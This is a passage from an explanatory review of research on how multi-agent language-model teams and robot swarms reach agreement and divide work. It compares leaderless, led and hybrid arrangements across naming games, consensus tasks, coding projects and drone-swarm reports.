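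In clustered networks, partners matched about nine times out of ten, but several names usually survived because each cluster had settled on its own name. As in the row of ten agents that stayed split six to four, agents rarely met anyone who disagreed. With a memory of ten, clustered groups settled after about 190 interactions, compared with 615 in the other networks, but they ended up more divided. Anyone monitoring only how often pairs of agents succeed could mistake this for consensus.

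Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, has no uniform effect either. In the games by De Nobili and colleagues, a language model acted as the hearer and answered yes or no to a proposed word. A yes made both agents drop all their other words. Let π be the probability of a yes when the word is on the hearer's list, and φ the probability when it is not. The ordinary naming game has π = 1 and φ = 0. With two words left in a large, well-mixed group, the team's equations predict agreement if

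3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

The researchers simulated 150 agents with each of three small open models. With Llama 3.1, raising the temperature from 0.05 to 2.0 lowered π from about 1 to 0.55 and raised φ to about 0.5 early in the game, so agreement took longer. Mistral 7B answered almost perfectly at every temperature. Phi-3 agents were slowest at the lowest temperature, where they had not agreed on one word after 175,000 interactions. They did agree at higher temperatures.

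Some of this may come from the wording of the prompt, which asked the hearer whether to add the word to its list. "No" is a sensible reply if the word is already there, but the game counted it as a failure. Phi-3 gave that reply at least a quarter of the time. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could change the rates, but did not test one.

### Whose label wins when the models differ

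The groups described so far consisted of copies of a single model, but many real systems combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested which model's choice a mixed group adopts. They took a strong, a medium and a weak model from each of seven families: Claude 5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5, Gemini and Gemma 4.

Each game had 24 agents, eight from each of three models, and three meaningless five-letter labels. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and its memory started with 20 copies of the label assigned to its model. In each interaction, a random speaker said a label, and a random listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. The prompt did not mention agreement or offer a reward.

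In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often, over 108 games per family. In games between 12 agents of a stronger model and 12 of a weaker one, the stronger model's label won 67 per cent of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude 5 and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5. In games that mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, fairly close to the one third expected by chance.

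Minegishi and colleagues explain the result with an equation for the share x of all statements that use each label:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²).

Here wₖ is the "assertion strength" of the model that introduced label k, and the sum runs over all labels. One unit of τ is the time an agent takes to replace its whole memory, about 20 rounds. The fitted strengths for the three Gemma 4 models are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the statements, the strongest model's label grows at a rate of 0.043, the medium model's grows at 0.016 and the weakest model's shrinks at 0.059.

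With only two labels, the first one grows if w₁x₁ exceeds w₂x₂. The largest Gemma model's label would therefore beat the smallest's from any starting share above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42 per cent. Majority rule weighted by quality has a similar threshold, but here neither label is better than the other, so the group may settle on one because a stronger model started with it.

Assertion strength measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its memory. If 60 per cent of the labels in its memory are the same, an agent with a strength of zero gives that label 60 per cent of the time, and a stronger agent gives it more often. Stronger agents therefore repeat their own label for longer than weaker ones, which drift towards the labels they receive. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models exaggerate the majority because they are better at following examples in a prompt, but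 this is a conjecture. They also estimated the strengths from the same games that the equation is meant to explain, and only for the three open model families. It would be a better test to measure each model's strength separately and then predict which agents win.

The number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly as N^1.3 to N^1.4, where N is the number of agents. This is slightly slower than the N^1.5 of the ordinary naming game. Going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the number of interactions by 14 to 19, so each agent had to speak about twice as many times. Doubling the memory length increased the number of interactions by roughly 50 to 90 per cent.

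### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested deliberate agreement by telling groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In each round, all agents broadcast a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds had voted to stop or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded only if all its members held the same number and one of them had started with it.

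Agents with a fixed rule could agree after a single exchange, because everyone sees every number and they could all adopt the lowest one. The language-model agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs, although none of them was dishonest. Groups using Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time, while groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16.

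Warning agents in the prompt that some of them might be dishonest also lowered the success rate of Qwen3-14B groups, from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Actual liars reduced success further, even though they had to send everyone the same message and so were weaker than full Byzantine agents. They rarely pushed the group to an invalid number, but most failed groups ran out of time.

The trimming filters described earlier solve much of this problem. Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and added liars. When every agent could hear every other, groups without the filter often failed, even when there were few enough liars for agreement to be possible in theory. Removing extreme values before the agents saw them raised success to about 100 per cent. In a partly connected network, the honest agents did well without the filter,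 and it added little.

The filter also helped when no agents lied. Six of ten groups agreed without it, and all ten agreed when it removed the six lowest and six highest numbers. With 15 agents, that leaves at most three numbers from the middle of the range. Because the filter had narrowed the choice this far before the model read its prompt, the result is better evidence for the fixed rule than for the model's ability to coordinate.

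### Stronger models and larger networks

Both number experiments used small open models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about stronger models. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including some of the best available in mid-2025, on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents that could message only their neighbours. In one task, all agents had to announce the same value, 0 or 1. In another, exactly one agent had to declare itself leader. In a third, each agent had to choose a group that none of its neighbours chose, as agents might when dividing up work. The table shows the success rates for six of the models.

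| Model | Same value | One leader | Different group from every neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 per cent | 96 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 per cent | 89 per cent | 62 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 per cent | 86 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 per cent | 56 per cent | 20 per cent |
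| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 per cent | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

The better models almost always agreed on a value, but this task was easier than the number game because there were only two options and the agents had no starting values to reconcile. If every copy of a model prefers 1, the group can succeed without exchanging any useful messages. Identical preferences do not help in the third task, where agents had to end up different, and that task was much harder for every model.

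Two common causes of failure in the transcripts were that agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out and that they assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including false statements about the network.

Grötschla and colleagues tested larger networks with only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Groups of Gemini agents agreed on a value 85 per cent of the time in the small networks, but success on all five of the benchmark's tasks fell to nearly zero with 100 agents. This does not show at what size newer models would fail. In the mixed games, models as recent as Claude Opus 5 can settle on a shared label in groups of 24, but those games did not ask agents to agree on purpose or limit whom they could meet.

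### Agreement on the wrong answer

When a question has a correct answer, a group can agree too early. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of three agents that answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. After the agents read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13, so a majority vote after the first round would have chosen the wrong answer.

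Their protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only if enough agents support it for several rounds in a row. If it requires two supporters for two rounds, the group in the example has to continue for a third round, and it accepts 13 if the majority holds. The protocol stops as soon as the condition is met, without waiting for slow agents. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5 per cent of theirs. But Aegean still relies on a leader, which the agents elect much as in Raft, to collect and redistribute the answers.

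Ruan and colleagues prove that the answers never get worse from one round to the next if an agent always produces an answer at least as good as the best one it has seen. Their own data do not fully support this assumption. On questions from a US mathematics competition, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3 per cent correct to 54.4 per cent after seeing the answers and reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had been right 70 per cent of the time, so under the assumption Llama should have reached at least 70 per cent.

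In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaderless teams make good use of their best member. Four different models, from a pool ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs the researchers told the team which member knew the most about the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five tests.

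| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member. These figures compare ordinary discussion with the last column, an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. The teams were only slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and clearly worse on MATH-500. When told who the expert was, they beat the best single model on four of the five tests, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. A real team would also rarely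 know who is most expert on each question.

Stronger evidence that teams waste expertise comes from an exercise in which agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning about every item. Teams of four made errors 79 per cent larger than that agent made alone, and 82 per cent larger when they knew who the expert was. The gap grew as the team grew from two members to eight. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The exercise used two older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

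Transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too much. In the Moon exercise, teams whose members proposed more middle positions did worse (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap), and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. If the expert correctly ranks an item first and the three others rank it ninth, an equal average puts it seventh, close to the majority's mistake.

The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to mislead the others, the team's results barely changed. In the example above, dropping the highest and lowest ranks removes the expert's opinion, just as it would remove a liar's. A rule that uses only the values cannot distinguish an expert from a liar, so the agents have to be able to judge the reasons. Minegishi and colleagues cite a later study by Pappu and co-workers in which mixed teams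 beat their strongest member when correct reasoning was easy to recognise, but when it was hard to recognise, plausible but wrong reasoning crowded it out.

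## When does a group do better without a leader?

A coordinator is a member or outside program that assigns work or decides for the group. Like the central planner described earlier, it reduces the number of messages the group sends. Twenty agents need 190 links if they all talk to one another, but only 19 if one of them coordinates the rest. A coordinator that hands out every task also prevents two agents from doing the same one.

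A group with a coordinator may stop if the coordinator fails, and everyone waits if it falls behind. Fixed assignments also make a group wait for its slowest member. Suppose five agents have four tasks each, and four of the agents need one minute per task while the fifth needs two. The job takes eight minutes. If the agents instead take a new task whenever they are free, they finish in five or six minutes, but they need some way to avoid taking the same task.

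### Two accounts of coding agents

Two software companies have described large programming projects in which agents claimed tasks for themselves. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. No agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. After doing the work, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another task. The agents could communicate only through the code and notes they left in the shared project.

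They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three types of processor, but for one of them it needs help from GCC, an existing compiler.

The arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stalled when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents did not help.

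Carlini got the agents making progress again by dividing the problem. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If ten files each trigger a different bug, and each agent compiles a random tenth of the files with the agents' compiler, then an agent encounters one bug on average, usually a different one from its teammates. The agents had no coordinator, but Carlini did a coordinator's work from outside the group. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

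In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports a worse start at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Cursor's agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without it.

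A single lock can limit a group's output even if every agent uses it properly. If an agent needs the lock for 4 minutes of each 10-minute round of work, the group can complete at most one round every 4 minutes, which is 2.5 times the output of one agent, however many agents it has. Anthropic's agents had a separate lock for each task, so an agent holding one blocked only those that wanted the same task.

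Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Separating roles solved most of the problem. Planner agents now explore the code and create tasks, workers complete one task at a time without coordinating, and a judge agent decides after each cycle whether to continue. With this system, agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week, and Lin reports that hundreds of workers can share one project with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

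The two projects probably turned out differently because their agents chose work in different ways. Anthropic's agents had a list of failing tests that showed what remained to be done, so each could take what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Cursor's agents decided what to do by looking at what the others were doing, so none had a reason to start on the hard parts.

Both accounts come from companies that sell these agents, and neither includes a measured comparison. Cursor changed its prompts as well as its structure, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. Line count is also a poor measure of quality. Even with all optimisations on, Anthropic's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.

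### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements under controlled conditions in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Teams of up to five copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) worked on programming projects with 20 subtasks each. In some projects nearly all the subtasks were independent, and in others most had to be done in sequence.

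The structure of a project limits how much any team can gain. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law says that s agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2.

In half of the experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks before the run, and in the other half the agents chose them. The table shows the medians.

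| Measure | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a single agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, rewrote finished work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over unfinished work from slow ones.

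This is weaker evidence for having a leader than it seems. The researchers call the preassigned teams centralised, but no agent led them. The teams started with a correct plan made by people who already knew which subtasks depended on which. A leading agent would have to spend time making the plan and might get it wrong.

Two months later, some of the same researchers tested a real leading agent. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents analyse data, debug a program and extend a software library. In one arrangement a leader assigned work to four workers, and in another all five were peers.

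The researchers' own design was a hybrid in which workers share a list of subtasks that shows which ones must wait for others. Workers can propose new subtasks and claim any that are ready. A leader approves changes to the list and can take a stalled subtask away from its worker, which it did in 36 per cent of runs.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Time | Overwrites per run | Text processed (thousands of tokens) |
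|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and four workers | 70 per cent | 5.9 minutes | 22.8 | 379 |
| Five peers | 74 per cent | 3.7 minutes | 35.4 | 419 |
| Hybrid with a shared list | 80 per cent | 3.5 minutes | 4.3 | 148 |

The peers were about as accurate as the led teams and took more than a third less time, although they overwrote one another's work more often. The hybrid was slightly more accurate and faster than the peers, but the differences are small enough to be chance. It used about a third as many tokens as the peers did. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost.

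In another version, the leader drew up the list at the start and nobody could change it. This version did as well as the hybrid at extending the library, where the agents knew from the outset which functions to write, with 40 per cent correct. At debugging it scored 44 per cent, while the hybrid and the peers both scored 100. Agents discover bugs as they work, so a plan made at the start misses some.

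### Taking turns

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four ways for a team to write a joint answer to an invented business problem:

- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns roles, and the others then work at the same time.
- **Fixed order:** agents take turns. Each reads the finished contributions of those before it, then chooses its own role or stays out.
- **Announced intentions:** all agents announce the roles they want, then make their final choices at the same time.
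- **Full autonomy:** all agents choose at the same time, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on four criteria, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1 mini, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, announced intentions 0.510 and full autonomy 0.503. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875, which was 14 per cent higher than the coordinator's 0.767, a difference of about 1.7 of the 16 points. Two other models showed similar gaps.

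The fixed order succeeds not only because it lacks a coordinator but also because its agents take turns and can read one another's finished work. The agents under the coordinator all wrote at once. However, taking turns is slow. If each of 16 agents needs a minute, the fixed order takes 16 minutes and the coordinator's team takes two.

A weaker model can do worse when its agents choose their own roles. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 per cent higher with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, but the open model GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent lower. Yet GLM-5 was among the models that did better in a fixed order than under a coordinator, so even a weaker model can choose its own role well if it sees what the others have done. Language models, not people, graded the answers, and they may favour longer ones.

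### Which kinds of work suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table shows, in per cent, how much higher or lower the teams' success rate was than the single agents' for five of the six kinds of work.

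| Work | Team with a coordinator | Peers who discuss | Agents that do not communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8 | +74.5 | +57 |
| Searching the web | +0.2 | +9.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks with many tools | −1.2 | +5.6 | −11 |
| Fixing software | −3.1 | −5.4 | −15 |
| Planning in a crafting game | −50.3 | −41.5 | −70 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can follow the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and makes the object in three steps. Teams assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and used up their budget on messages.

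Averaged over all the tasks, teams of peers succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time, single agents 46.6 per cent and teams with a coordinator 46.3 per cent. Whether a task could be divided therefore mattered far more than whether the team had a leader. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, which was the study's most robust result. Giving teams and single agents the same computing budget makes the comparison fair, but it understates what teams offer in practice, because people often run several agents to use more computing power at once.

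Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. The factor, set at 1 for a single agent, was 4.4 with a coordinator, 5.1 for a hybrid, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for agents that did not communicate. A coordinator can catch an error before it enters the final answer, while agents that do not communicate have nobody to check their work. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Agents that did not communicate failed 63 per cent of tasks, 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent for single agents. The factor did not predict success by itself once the researchers had accounted for other differences between teams.

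### When messages fail

A coordinator depends on its messages getting through. In the simulated defence game described earlier, Ullah and colleagues also tested a team in which one defender's language model commanded all four defenders. Intruders got past this team in 32 per cent of runs, about twice as often as they got past the team that resolved conflicts by auction. The commanded team did no better than defenders who each followed their own highest bid.

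Worse communication hurt the performance of the commander's team most. Its failure rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages got lost in bursts and by 18 when radio range was short (95 per cent interval 1 to 36), while the auction team's changed by at most 5. Putting a stronger model in command reduced the failure rate by 12 points on a perfect network. These results come from a simple two-dimensional simulation, and the researchers make no claim about deployed systems.

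### Agreeing without negotiating

Identical agents may need very little communication. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, placed two to six agents on a grid with the same number of goals, and each goal needed a different agent. Each agent ranked the goals and shared its ranking with the others once. If several wanted the same goal, each separately asked its own copy of the same model which agent should have it.

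Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G because it is closer, robot 2 must go to H and the team finishes after 8 steps. If robot 2 takes G instead, the team finishes after 5. The agents therefore have to agree on which robot takes G, and should choose robot 2. In the simulation, agents that disagreed waited a step and tried again, and after a second disagreement the simulation chose at random.

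The runs produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven small open models agreed on the first attempt more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99 per cent of the time. The two Llama models agreed 61 and 71 per cent of the time. With every model, the team finished sooner on average than under a rule that always gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number.

A short program would have done even better. Each prompt listed the distances and the result of each choice, so robots that all applied the same formula to these numbers would agree every time. The robots described earlier agree this way when each solves the whole assignment problem itself. The copies in this test also had identical information, which agents in the field rarely have.

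### Robots that follow a supervisor

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, compared led and leaderless robots directly. In 2,000 simulated trials, ground robots had to visit all 256 cells of an arena four metres square, using one of five methods:

1. The robots wander at random.
2. The robots wander, but hovering drones send them away from any spot where more than a quarter of the group has gathered.
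3. The robots sweep the arena in a line, guided by several drones that each see only part of it.
4. The robots sweep in a line, guided by one drone that sees everything.
5. The robots follow lanes planned in advance, and one drone keeps them on course.

With eight ground robots, the three guided methods (3 to 5) covered at least 99.9 per cent of the cells on average. The wandering robots covered about 92 per cent and took twice as long. Sixteen wandering robots reached 98 per cent, but by going over the same ground more often.

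Breakdowns narrowed the guided groups' lead but did not reverse it. When four of the eight ground robots broke down, the wandering groups ended with about 80 per cent coverage and the guided groups with about 60. But the wandering groups took up to three times as long, and after the same amount of time the guided groups had usually covered at least as much. The guided robots would have done better if they could have changed their routes after a breakdown.

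The drones never failed, so the experiment did not test the fault that should hurt a led group most. Random wandering is also a weak baseline. Robots that divided the arena by bidding, for example, might have come much closer to the performance of the supervised ones.

### A hierarchy that builds itself

The method with several drones uses a system from *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), designed to combine central control with the robustness of a swarm. Every robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two groups meet, they can merge, and one brain then gives up its position. Sensor reports pass up the hierarchy and instructions pass down, and each robot communicates only with those directly above and below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same plan.

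In one mission, robots had to choose the larger of two openings in a wall. Those that could see an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. The group thus chose its leader collectively, much as servers running Raft do.

The system succeeded in every mission with up to 12 real robots. In simulations of 65 robots, each with a two-thirds chance of breaking down, the remaining robots regrouped and carried on, even if the brain was lost. Groups of up to 125 simulated robots always formed a single hierarchy in time. Groups of 125 to 220 failed to do so in about 5 per cent of trials, and groups of 220 to 250 in about 20 per cent. A hierarchy also has weak points below the top. When a real drone failed, some of the ground robots under it lost contact with the group.

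This counts as a led group because one robot is in charge at any moment. But no robot has that role in advance, and losing the leader does not end the mission. In Jamshidpey and colleagues' comparison, the system also matched the coverage and speed of a single drone that could see the whole arena, although none of the system's own drones could.

### Drone groups in use

Groups of drones that divide roles among themselves have already been used in combat, but the public evidence comes mostly from people who make or use them. OODA Loop's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which a senior Ukrainian officer and the company that makes the software said Ukraine had used swarms for much of the past year. Outside analysts called this the first known routine use of swarms in combat.

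Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes drones that settle the order and timing of their actions after launch. The company, Swarmer, says humans approve the strikes. A Swarmer representative told Defense One (2025) that computers can work together far more efficiently than people and on a much wider scale, but this is a sales claim, not a measurement.

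According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the swarms usually have three drones and sometimes eight, and tests have involved up to 25. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. If every drone is linked to every other, 3 drones need 3 links, 8 need 28 and 25 need 300, so this problem gets worse quickly as swarms grow.

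Independent commentators are more general. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) says that swarm drones depend largely on AI to work together and distribute tasks, but does not assess how well any system does this. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* notes that Operation Spider's Web, a famous mass attack, reportedly had a separate pilot for each drone. A well-coordinated attack therefore doesn't prove that the drones coordinated themselves. The article also discusses who is accountable for what a swarm does. This is difficult to determine because, by the definition in the opening section, nobody can attribute a collective decision to any one member.

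### Conditions that favour each arrangement

| Condition | Arrangement that did better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent tasks, and tests that show what is left to do | No coordinator, with a separate lock for each task | Carlini |
| A large project in which agents have to find their own tasks | Planners and workers | Lin |
| A known list of subtasks that depend on one another | A plan made in advance | Mieczkowski and colleagues, March study |
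| Subtasks that emerge during the work | Peers, or a hybrid with a shared list | Mieczkowski and colleagues, May study |
| Steps that must follow one another | A single agent | Kim and colleagues |
| Unreliable communication | Peers with a rule for resolving conflicts | Ullah and colleagues |
| A supervisor that sees the whole area and does not fail | The supervisor | Jamshidpey and colleagues |
| A need for one plan, with a leader that may fail | A hierarchy that replaces its own leader | Zhu and colleagues |

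The evidence is strongest for the rows on known and emerging subtasks, sequential steps and supervised robots, which are based on repeated controlled trials. The first two rows are each based on a single project or company. The evidence for the last row shows that such a hierarchy works but doesn't compare it with a fixed leader that fails.

A leader's failure does less harm if the group can replace the leader. Suppose a supervisor halves the time a job takes but fails in a share f of attempts, and after each failure the group starts again with a new supervisor. The group then needs 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. Even if every failure wastes a whole attempt, it is faster on average than a leaderless group if f is below one half. If the group cannot replace its supervisor, a share f of its jobs never get done.
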